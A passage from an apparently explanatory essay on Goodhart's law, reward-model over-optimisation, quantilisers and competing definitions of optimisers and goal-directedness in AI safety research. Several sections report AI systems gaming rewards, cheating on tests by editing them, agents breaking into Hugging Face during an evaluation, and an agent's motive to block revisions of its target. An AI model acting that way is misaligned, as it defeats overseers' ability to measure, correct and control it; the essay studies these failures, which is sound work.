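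The theorem depends mainly on the first condition. The parcel-sorting machine doesn't meet it, but a machine that could redirect nearly all of society's resources would come much closer. The theorem therefore makes the third premise of the argument about superintelligence more precise, but it assumes the machine's enormous reach. The unlimited loss also depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. If they can't fall below a level people can live with, the harm is limited to what people can live with.

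Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the machine to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was. A suitably chosen proxy then tracks true value, but designers would need a way to protect things they never thought to list. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy so that it covers whatever matters most to them at the time. This works if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from revising its target. The reasoning behind instrumental convergence implies that a powerful agent would have a motive to prevent those revisions.

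A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a system that must pass through an intermediate stage to reach its goal. Its designers mistakenly give it a small reward for being at that stage. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but is possible only about once every 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 points a step. If the intermediate stage earns 5 points a step, the system gets fifty times as much by staying there and never reaching the goal. The paper proves that even a slight confusion of means and ends can cause severe misalignment in this model. If the means is money or computing power, a system trained this way would gather resources for their own sake.

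### Over-optimising a reward model

All of this is theory. The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chat systems. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a *reward model* to predict those choices as a proxy for human judgement, and then optimise a language model to score well on the reward model.

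Paying people to judge enough answers to trace the whole effect would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the results. Finally, they optimised language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

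They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers to a question and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model's own parameters change. In both cases Gao and colleagues measured how far the results had moved from the original model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

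With 1,024 answers, the natural logarithm is 6.93 and the fraction is just under 1, so the divergence is about 5.9 nats, or 8.6 bits. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. The divergence is less than ten bits, the base-2 logarithm of 1,024, because the best of 1,024 random answers isn't always in the top 1/1,024 of everything the model could write. For large *n*, doubling the number of answers adds about one bit.

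The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score kept climbing. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the early gains and β how soon they turn into losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and two invented values of β, the gold scores would be:

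| Answers compared | Divergence | Gold score if β = 0.2 | Gold score if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.6 bits | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 1,024 | 8.6 bits | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 14.4 bits | 1.16 | 2.16 |

When β is 0.2, the peak comes at about 1,400 answers. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion, so best-of-n over-optimises fairly slowly as the number of answers grows. Reinforcement learning is not slowed in this way, because each update starts from the last one and *d* grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates. Its curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

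Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model didn't over-optimise more. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in this experiment the penalty did no more than stopping training early would have done.

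Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000. But reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or decline. A given number of bits therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods, which is a problem for any attempt to measure optimisation in bits.

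Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mostly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping. They didn't expect the adversarial form, because their language models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. The gold model also left out the gap between what people choose and what they want. An earlier experiment showed this gap when a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without doing so.

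Later work extended the finding to methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived an upper limit on how much optimisation can increase the true reward, and the resulting law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments.

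Over-optimisation is well established for reward models. It is gradual and predictable over the range researchers have measured, and better reward models postpone it. That should reassure developers who can check the true score as they go, but it is less reassuring when nobody can, because the proxy score keeps rising after the true score has peaked.

### Rare but enormous errors

The penalty for moving away from the original model keeps a system close to behaviour that people have already seen. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether this offers protection depends on how often the proxy makes huge errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve or any distribution whose tail shrinks exponentially.

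Suppose the chance that an answer's reward is too high by more than *t* is 1 in *t*², a heavy-tailed distribution. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. A system that produces them 1% of the time gains at least about 10 points of average reward, while diverging from the original model by only 0.08 nats. Errors above a million normally occur once in a trillion answers. Producing those once in 100,000 answers also gains about 10 points, but the divergence falls to about 0.00015 nats. By going further into the tail, the system can gain any amount of average reward while its behaviour hardly differs from the original model's. Its answers are no more useful than before, because nearly all of the extra reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

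If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same strategy is impractical, because producing errors above 1,000 just 1% of the time would take a divergence of about 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit, provided that true value has no upper bound.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using random text and text written by a chat model. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for text that one of the reward models would overrate. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats and add only about 0.02 to the average reward.

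Catastrophic Goodhart has therefore been proved possible, but it did not appear in the tests. The hopeful theorem assumes that errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably aren't. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes its largest errors on those answers, which also differ in quality from short ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formal account that doesn't assume independence. Developers can also rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward.

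### Cheating on tests

A pass-or-fail test limits the score a system can get, but it can still earn full marks without doing the work. Kwa and colleagues describe a 2016 AI that learned to get a high score in a racing video game without finishing the course. Similarly, if a model trained by reinforcement learning on software tests can edit the tests or find the expected answers, it can get the same reward for cheating as for solving the problem. A stronger model may solve more problems honestly, but it can also find more ways to cheat.

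Cheating then makes it harder to measure how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating.

For example, suppose that on 100 eight-hour tasks a model succeeds honestly 45 times, cheats 20 times and fails 35 times. If the evaluators count cheating as failure, the success rate is 45% and the time horizon is below eight hours. If they count it as success, the rate is 65%. If they discard the cheating attempts, it is 45 out of 80, or 56%. Either of the last two choices puts the time horizon above eight hours. None of the three rates measures how well the model would have done if cheating had been impossible, because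 it might have solved some of those 20 tasks honestly.

Gao and colleagues' models in 2022 could only drift towards answers that a fixed reward model overrated. An agent that can use a computer can act on the test itself, or on systems outside it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. The smooth curves from 2022 are a poor guide to such cases, because an agent that discovers a single exploit can suddenly go from doing the task to getting a full score without doing it.

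### Optimising less

If strong optimisation of a flawed target is the problem, one remedy is to optimise less. Yudkowsky already leaned this way in 2004, when he guessed that people would want a superintelligence acting on humanity's behalf to *satisfice* (settle for a good enough outcome) rather than maximise. He imagined it giving civilisation "emergency first aid" and leaving people to decide their own future.

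But a machine that accepts any "good enough" plan might choose a disastrous one. Even a modest goal can also lead to endless checking that it has been met, as in Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact rule. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a machine that must make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash.

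Taylor's *quantiliser* starts from a base distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as the trading plans that human traders use. It ranks the plans by the proxy, keeps the best fraction *q* and picks one at random, in proportion to how common each is in the base distribution. With *q* = 1, it imitates the traders. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the plans that traders might use.

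The rule limits harm that the proxy ignores. Let *D(a)* be the base probability of plan *a*, *Q(a)* the quantiliser's probability of choosing it, and *c(a)* its hidden cost, which is never negative. Keeping only a fraction *q* of the base makes each surviving plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1 ÷ q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

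So the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the base behaviour. Suppose one ordinary trading plan in 100,000 causes a crash that costs $10 billion. Imitating traders then has an expected cost of $100,000 per plan. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1% has an expected cost of at most $10 million, even if every plan that causes a crash is in that top 1%. If the most profitable plan causes a crash, a maximiser will choose it, and the crash will cost $10 billion.

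The bound holds even if the designers don't know which plans are harmful. According to *when to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that quantilisers get the highest expected proxy score of any rule with the same limit on how much it can increase a plan's probability. Best-of-*n* selection has a similar guarantee. An answer can win only if it is among the *n* that the model writes, so its chance of winning is at most *n* times its chance of being written in a single attempt. Developers who choose the best of 100 answers are therefore using something close to a quantiliser with *q* = 1%.

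The guarantee is weakest for the tasks where people most want help. If only one in a billion of the molecules chemists might try would cure a disease, the quantiliser needs a *q* of about one in a billion to find it reliably, and this may multiply the ordinary risk by a billion. Long plans create a similar difficulty. If the quantiliser picks from the top 10% at each of six steps, a particular sequence can become a million times more likely than if people were choosing. Designers can avoid this by ranking whole plans, but then they need to know how likely people are to come up with each one.

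Kwa and colleagues also study a system that picks at random among all options above some proxy score. If the proxy's errors are independent of true value and their tail is heavy enough, raising the required score eventually brings the average true value back down to that of the base behaviour. A very small *q* could then increase the risk with almost no benefit.

Some critics think that mild optimisation doesn't address the real danger, which is conflict. A machine built to make a fixed number of paperclips has a reason to stop people if it expects them to switch it off before it finishes. This is a good objection to relying on modest goals alone, but it is weaker against a quantiliser with a large *q*, because people who make paperclips hardly ever attack anyone who wants to close the factory, so such plans stay rare. Commercial pressure may be a greater difficulty, because a firm whose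 quantiliser earns less than a rival's maximiser has a reason to lower *q* and can do so by changing one number.

### Is human value fragile?

How much this matters in the long run depends partly on how exact the target has to be. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, meaning that losing just one of several essential components would leave the future almost worthless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes his examples in an essay on the control of AI. A superintelligence that knew everything about human values except boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. One that didn't value contact with reality might put everyone in a pleasant simulation, and one that didn't value consciousness might leave no conscious beings to enjoy anything.

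Carlsmith knows of no better formal argument for this than extremal Goodhart. Two ways of ranking outcomes may agree across all familiar cases but can still disagree in the far larger space that extreme optimisation searches. The best outcome by one ranking might then be no better than a random outcome by the other. He says the argument isn't airtight, since someone still has to show when and why the rankings stop agreeing.

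Carlsmith's main reply is that nothing in the argument is specific to machines. People's values differ too, and some of his own friends would be happy with a perfect experience repeated forever or a life in a simulation. If small differences in values are fatal under extreme optimisation, those friends would be as dangerous to Yudkowsky as a paperclip maximiser if they gained that much power. Even people who agree that pleasure is all that matters might define it slightly differently and ruin the future by one another's standards. Taken far enough, the reasoning implies that one could trust nobody else with such power, and perhaps not even oneself after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith doesn't attribute this conclusion to Yudkowsky, and he thinks many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser.

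One defence of Yudkowsky is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient assumption that nobody has defended. Anyone who makes it would also need to explain why an AI trained on human behaviour would not come to agree with people.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, omitting attributes does more damage than weighting one wrongly. The best achievable total is 20. A machine that includes all four attributes but gives one of them twice its proper weight reaches 18.9, while a machine that omits two reaches 14.1. The wrong weight does little damage here because each attribute gets harder to increase as it rises, so even a biased machine keeps some of all four. This suggests that many ordinary disagreements between people are tolerable even under strong optimisation. Yudkowsky's examples all omit something,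 as do the views of Carlsmith's friends, who see no value in variety or in contact with reality. Carlsmith's reply therefore counts against the claim that any small error ruins everything. It does not refute the narrower claim that some omissions would be terrible, whether the optimiser is a machine or a person.

The theorems and the reward-model experiments cannot establish how likely the worst case is. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) reviews several studies of Goodhart's law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, and finds that none of them directly examines which models would be informative about extinction.

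Carlsmith notes, from the comparison with people, that societies have never relied on everybody sharing the same values. They also rely on laws, rivals and checks on power, so people's safety doesn't depend on what a neighbour would do as an all-powerful dictator. Much of the danger in the argument comes from imagining an optimiser that nobody can stop. He adds that dividing power among several AIs would not by itself protect people, who may still fare badly if all of those AIs are indifferent to human welfare and people have nothing to offer them.

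## 2018 to 2026: Competing definitions of an optimiser

To apply any of these arguments to a real machine, people first need to know whether it is an optimiser. Reliably bringing about a result that would otherwise be improbable is not enough to make a machine an optimiser, because a bottle cap does that too. Water in an open bottle evaporates or spills, and the cap makes it far more likely to stay in, yet nobody thinks that a bottle cap optimises anything.

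In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan used this example, which he credits to fellow AI safety researcher Abram Demski, against definitions that compare the world containing a system to the world without it. Filan worried that programmers might train a neural network to control something without realising that the network itself picked actions by a score of its own. He wanted a definition that would let them check the code for this before running it.

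Yudkowsky had required that there be no simpler explanation than a goal. This rules out the bottle cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" explains everything it does. Filan was uncomfortable with that answer because he thought a program that optimises badly, in complicated ways that its source code predicts exactly, should still count as an optimiser. He therefore added an example with no simple description, his liver. The liver optimises his bank balance by the comparison test, because without it he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine anything else a liver could do that would make him much richer.

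One reader suggested that the cap and the liver are at least "downstream" from optimisers, since people designed one and evolution produced the other. Filan replied that under this test the Earth's crust would also count as downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns, because there would be far fewer hotels without it.

Filan later pointed out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that real optimisers can also fail the test. He borrowed the idea from thought experiments philosophers use to argue that people can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise. Suppose a dispatcher searches for the shortest route for a van and finds it, while a colleague stands by with the same route in case she fails. The van would take the same route without her, so she fails the test even though she optimised the journey.

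Another reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own factory, dedicated to staying on the bottle. Unlike an ordinary cap, which comes off when someone twists it, this one would stay on however hard people tried to remove it. The example suggests identifying optimisers by what happens when something gets in their way.

### Systems that recover from disturbance

Alex Flint built a definition on that idea in *The ground of optimization* (2020). An *optimising system* tends to move from any of a broad set of arrangements, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller *target set*, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint applies the definition to a whole physical system, including both the thing that optimises and the thing it optimises.

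Flint's first example is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess *x* and uses gradient descent to reduce (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x*² is 2. The slope is 4*x*(*x*² − 2). With a starting guess of 1 and a step size of 0.05 (larger than Flint's, to save steps), the estimates run 1, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393. If someone then overwrites the estimate with 0.5 while the program is running, the next estimates are 0.675, 0.883, 1.099, 1.273, 1.370, 1.404 and 1.412, and the program still ends up at 1.41421. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

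Not every first guess leads to the square root of two, although Flint writes that the guess can be any number. A small negative guess leads to minus the square root of two, and a guess of zero stays at zero because the slope there is zero. With his step size of 0.001, any guess above about 22.4 makes the estimates swing further and further away. The example therefore also illustrates his general point that every optimising system's basin has an edge, and he says that a system pushed over it "dies".

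A team of builders with materials and a blueprint is another optimising system. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. A satellite is not an optimising system, because a push leaves it in a new orbit and it does not tend to return to the old one. Billiard balls in motion are not one either, because moving one of them changes where they come to rest.

A ball in a valley counts, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and does so even after a nudge. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, however, the ball stops there. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over the barrier and deal with many other obstacles, so the system with the robot optimises more strongly. It is also easier to break in some ways, because one wrong bit in the robot's memory might disable it. Flint uses these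 examples to introduce three measures:

- *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
- *Duality* is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that it optimises. The robot and the ball divide clearly. A tree does not, even though it will grow back after someone cuts it down to the stump.
- *Retargetability* is whether a tiny physical change can give the system a different target and leave it equally robust. Reversing one sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point. No tiny change will make a ball on its own roll somewhere else. To give a tree leaves of another shape, one would have to edit the DNA in all its cells.

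The bottle cap fails Flint's definition because its basin is no larger than its target set. The cap keeps water in, but nothing brings back a drop that gets out. Flint thinks Filan's question about the liver has no answer. A person who works for money is part of an optimising system that can get round many obstacles, and the liver is necessary to that system. But asking whether the liver does the optimising is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

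A reviewer of the essay pointed out that mathematicians already call such target sets "attractors", and that the clause about disturbances is redundant because a system that reaches its target from everywhere in the basin will also reach it after any disturbance that leaves it in the basin. The reviewer's main objection was that the definition omits learning. An agent can steer towards its goal in many possible worlds without being told which one it is in, so the reviewer proposed that agency is optimisation plus learning. In this sense, a robot that can handle an unfamiliar valley is an agent, and one that follows a fixed map of a single valley is not. Flint comes closest to defining an agent when he discusses retargetability, but he says only that it may point to something similar.

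The reviewer is right that "optimising system" is, on its own, a poor category for thinking about AI risk. It would also include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different precautions, and it leaves out harm done in a single step. Flint's example of an AI that is not an optimising system is a network that identifies faces in a single pass. A network of the same type might one day output the design of a dangerous virus. Altering its numbers halfway through the calculation would just produce a wrong answer, so the network would have almost no basin, but that lack would not make the virus design any less dangerous.

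### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the kind of definition Filan wanted, one based on internal workings. Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition does not depend on the effects of the system's behaviour. A bottle cap is not an optimiser because it runs no search, although the person who designed it was an optimiser.

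Gradient descent qualifies as an optimiser, so if the network it produces also searches, there are two optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimiser* and the network the *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below". They stress that the second term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. The network in the delivery example, which searched for routes with the fewest left turns, is a mesa-optimiser.

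An objective that the network uses in its search is also different from one that merely fits its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind a *behavioural objective*, and note that even a bottle cap arguably has one, which is to behave exactly like a bottle cap. Suppose a network learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit its behaviour equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a learned optimiser will pursue whichever objective it uses internally, possibly with great skill.

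They also offer a simple model of when training would produce such a network. Suppose the network must handle *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own strategy. Training can do a total of *P* bits of optimisation. It can spend them on tuning a separate response to each kind of situation, or on building a network that does *x* bits of searching for itself whenever it runs. Building that network costs *f(x)* bits. The optimisation available in each situation is then

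(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

With *P* = 1,000 and an invented cost of *f(x)* = *x*², the best division of effort is:

| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits from tuning, per situation | Bits from the network's own search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 97.5 | 5 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 25 |

When there are many situations, each gets less tuning, but a general method of search works in all of them, so varied environments favour learned optimisers. Noughts and crosses, by contrast, needs only a few fixed rules. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions, and they list pressures for and against learned optimisers. A penalty on running time favours rules of thumb, while a preference for short programs favours search, because a general method for solving mazes is shorter to describe than every turn of one long maze.

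On this definition, an agent differs from the delivery firm's route program in the kind of option it searches through. The program ranks lists of stops, while an agent ranks actions by their predicted effects on the world. The definition also explains how a network could be very capable at pursuing a goal its developers never chose.

This definition is hard to apply. *Risks from Learned Optimization* itself says that researchers have "no general and precise definition" of an optimiser and would struggle to tell whether a given network is one. For example, it is unclear whether a network that considers two options and picks the better one is searching. In a footnote, the paper adds that its real concern is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this. If search isn't necessary, people who look only for search could overlook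 a dangerous system made entirely of learned rules.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski made that criticism within months, in *Selection vs Control* (2019). He thought people were using "optimiser" for two different things. In *selection*, a process tries many candidates and gets a score for each, and only the final choice matters. The route program and gradient descent both do this. In *control*, a system acts in the world and gets only one attempt. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to correct its course but cannot fly every possible path and then pick the best.

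The distinction matters when measuring optimisation in bits. A selection process has an explicit list of candidates, so an observer can compare the one it selects with one picked at random from the list. The missile takes a single path, so the observer has to decide which other paths it might have taken.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection. Demski thought it left out some powerful systems, and arranged examples roughly by how agent-like they are. A bottle cap has no useful sensors or means of acting. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat and can achieve a good deal in a difficult environment, although no part of it seems to represent a target. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is but still steer by a formula, without search. A chess program is a controller because it has to play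 each game well at the first attempt, but it chooses each move by selection among many possible lines of play. Demski found the chess program clearly agent-like, but thought agency begins somewhere earlier in the list.

As the chess program shows, the strongest controllers that people know how to build contain a search. The search looks for plans that work well in a model, but those plans may still fail in reality. The delivery program can select the best route on its map and still control the van badly, by sending it to a closed bridge. Selection can also contain control, because each candidate takes time to test and a clever search must choose carefully which to try next.

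Demski could not find a single property that separates selection from control. Perfect feedback doesn't separate them, since a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Neither does whether earlier choices change later options. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds has the same options at every turn, but Demski regards this as control because each pull costs money. The best candidate he found was whether every step counts or only the end result, but this doesn't fit evolution, a standard case of selection in which organisms live and die at every step. He concluded that the terms may describe two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system, and that he was probably "still somewhat confused".

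The distinction is useful even without a sharp boundary. Demski suggested that a network that controls things without internal search might cause serious harm, but not through an explicitly planned betrayal. Tests designed to catch scheming would therefore miss it. A measure of control alone, however, would give a low score to a search that does nothing in the world except give its user a dangerous design.

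### Optimisation as a way of predicting

Someone who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen, or against the program Stockfish, can be almost certain of losing but can't predict their opponent's next move. Anyone who could reliably predict Stockfish's moves could play as well as it does. It is much easier to assume that Stockfish is trying to win and reason from there. On the predictive view, optimisation is just a way of looking at a process, which is useful when assuming a target makes the outcome easier to predict than the steps.

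By this definition, a ball rolling down a rugged mountain is not an optimiser. Assuming that it will reach the foot of the mountain would give the wrong answer, because it doesn't avoid the hollows where it can get stuck. To predict where it will stop, one has to follow the slope from place to place. Natural selection does count as an optimiser, since biologists can often predict that a population will become better adapted without knowing which mutations will occur.

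The predictive view resembles the *intentional stance* of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The intentional stance needs beliefs as well as goals, so the predictive view can use beliefs to separate agents from other optimisers. There is no need to ascribe beliefs to natural selection, but the behaviour of a driver who wants to reach the hospital and sets off in the wrong direction makes sense only if one knows that she misread the map. Levine (2026) makes a similar point in *Math for AI safety* about a pizza-delivery drone. Its goal is harmless, but if its map labels a motorway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic.

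Filan had rejected the predictive view because it breaks down for someone who has a program's source code and can calculate what it will do. Its supporters can reply that a person who reads Stockfish's code still can't run it in their head, so the easiest way for them to predict its moves is still from its goal. But a computer with a copy of Stockfish could reproduce every move without referring to the goal. Whether Stockfish is an optimiser then depends on the observer, which is awkward for anyone who wants to know whether a machine is dangerous.

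*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers the objection that the algorithms of AI systems leave no room for real intentional agency. It answers that, if Dennett's criterion is taken seriously, the usefulness of describing a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. *A Matter of Time* (2026) warns that if people see agency wherever an observer can identify a preferred state, the word doesn't distinguish much. It looks instead for systems that continually rebuild themselves and whose own existence is at stake. By that standard, a tree comes closer to being an agent than Stockfish, which can't repair its computer. The standard may describe living things well, but it is a poor guide to danger, because software can do a lot of harm while people maintain its hardware.

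For safety, the main weakness of the predictive view is that its predictions rest on behaviour already observed. An observer who has watched the maze network only among red doors can attribute the wrong goal to it and still predict its behaviour there perfectly.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Several researchers have turned the predictive view into mathematics. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed calculating the probability that an "agent" model describes a system better than a "device" model does. As *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes, they tested this only in small grid worlds. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, gave a score for how far a system pursues a particular goal. They first construct a model for every possible level of success at that goal, from the worst possible result, through pure chance, to the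 best. Apart from its level of success, each model behaves as unpredictably as possible. They then find the model that best predicts the system's actual choices. For a single choice, the score is

average log *p* (best-fitting model) − average log *p* (random choice)

where *p* is the probability that each model gave to what the system actually did.

Take a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also does so 80% of the time, so with natural logarithms the first term is

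0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

The second term is log ½, or −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because the measure shows that the result is no accident but not whether it is good or bad for the mouse.

Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, which was not true of several earlier measures of optimisation. The score is zero for any goal that the system cannot affect. It also grows with the number of choices, since each one can provide more evidence.

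MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a small grid beside a cliff while wind pushes it around. The more often the agent moved at random, the lower it scored. Enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four made the task easier and lowered the score of an agent that played perfectly, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal. But the score stayed high when they used a computer to search for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if only those squares were its goal.

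The score depends heavily on which effects one measures. A language model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt gets the highest possible score for "producing exactly this text", but that score is uninformative. If the model is steering towards something nobody thought to measure, the score may be misleadingly low. The score can also change with the system's surroundings. Two systems that differ only in their first move may end up in different places and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as evidence, and warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that there is none.

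A system may also fail at a task either because it does not try or because it is not able. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, separates these causes by first testing a model on parts of the task. Suppose a model has shown that it can measure a block accurately by taking twenty readings, and that it can stack blocks in order of height. If it then takes only two readings of each block when it has to build a tower, the poor result reflects a lack of effort, not ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tries to decode from a model's internal activity how it represents its surroundings and which steps it plans. This may reveal that an agent walking towards the wrong square is pursuing the right goal but has an inaccurate map.

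Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. In their example, a mouse running towards cheese might want that piece, any piece, or only to stop being hungry, and its behaviour fits all three goals. Goals become harder to identify when there are two mice. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and calculations about what each mouse thinks the other is thinking soon become unmanageable.

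Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter either, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal and part of what defines a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, since the networks were very simple classifiers and, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, the program may have been at fault. They suggest watching how agents behave together in realistic simulations.

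Rajcic and Søgaard's argument shows that a score for goal-directedness always depends on somebody's choice of goals and of a model. The scores can still be practical tools in suitable settings, as they accept. For example, developers who make the same choices each time could check whether a new version of a system pursues a given goal more persistently than the old one. But a low score would not show that the system has no other goals.

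### The same cases under each definition

The table applies the four approaches to the same six cases. Where the original works don't discuss a case, the entry is what their definition seems to imply.

| Case | Recovers from disturbance and reaches a small target? | Searches internally, using an explicit objective? | Easier to predict by assuming a goal? | Selection or control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
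| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | No | Hardly, because gravity explains its path | Neither |
| Bottle cap | No | No | No, a rigid object is the simpler description | Neither, or extremely weak control |
| Tree | Yes, with no separate part that optimises | No, it follows responses that evolution selected | Partly, because its full height is easier to predict than its branches | Control |
| Natural selection | Only if one can name a stable target | Doubtful, because nothing in it represents fitness | Yes | Selection |
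| Chess engine | Yes, since it wins from many positions against many replies | Yes | Yes, the clearest case | Control that uses selection |
| Language model | Not in a single pass, but perhaps when software lets it act, check the result and try again | Unknown without looking inside | It depends on the task | Control when it acts over many steps, possibly with selection inside |

All of the definitions count the chess engine as an optimiser, and none treats the bottle cap as an optimiser worth worrying about. They differ on simpler physical systems and living things. Natural selection is especially hard to fit under the search definition, because a population of wolves contains no record of the objective its members are supposedly scored on. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as a base optimiser, but they call this only an "evocative analogy".

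*Defining optimization*, another Dovetail page, states that there is "not a currently accepted formal definition" of an optimising system in the theory of agents. Dovetail is willing to count a ball in a valley as an optimiser, but considers agents a more interesting kind. Levine's invitation to mathematicians, from September 2026, likewise says that goals and beliefs still need precise definitions.

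Without an agreed definition, researchers can differ over what evidence would show that a language model is an optimiser. Two researchers could agree on everything a model did as it repaired a program after repeated failures. One might call it an optimiser because it kept returning to the same target, while the other might wait for evidence of a search inside the network. Experiments on the model's behaviour could then persuade only the first.

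## 2021 to 2025: Whether the argument applies to trained networks

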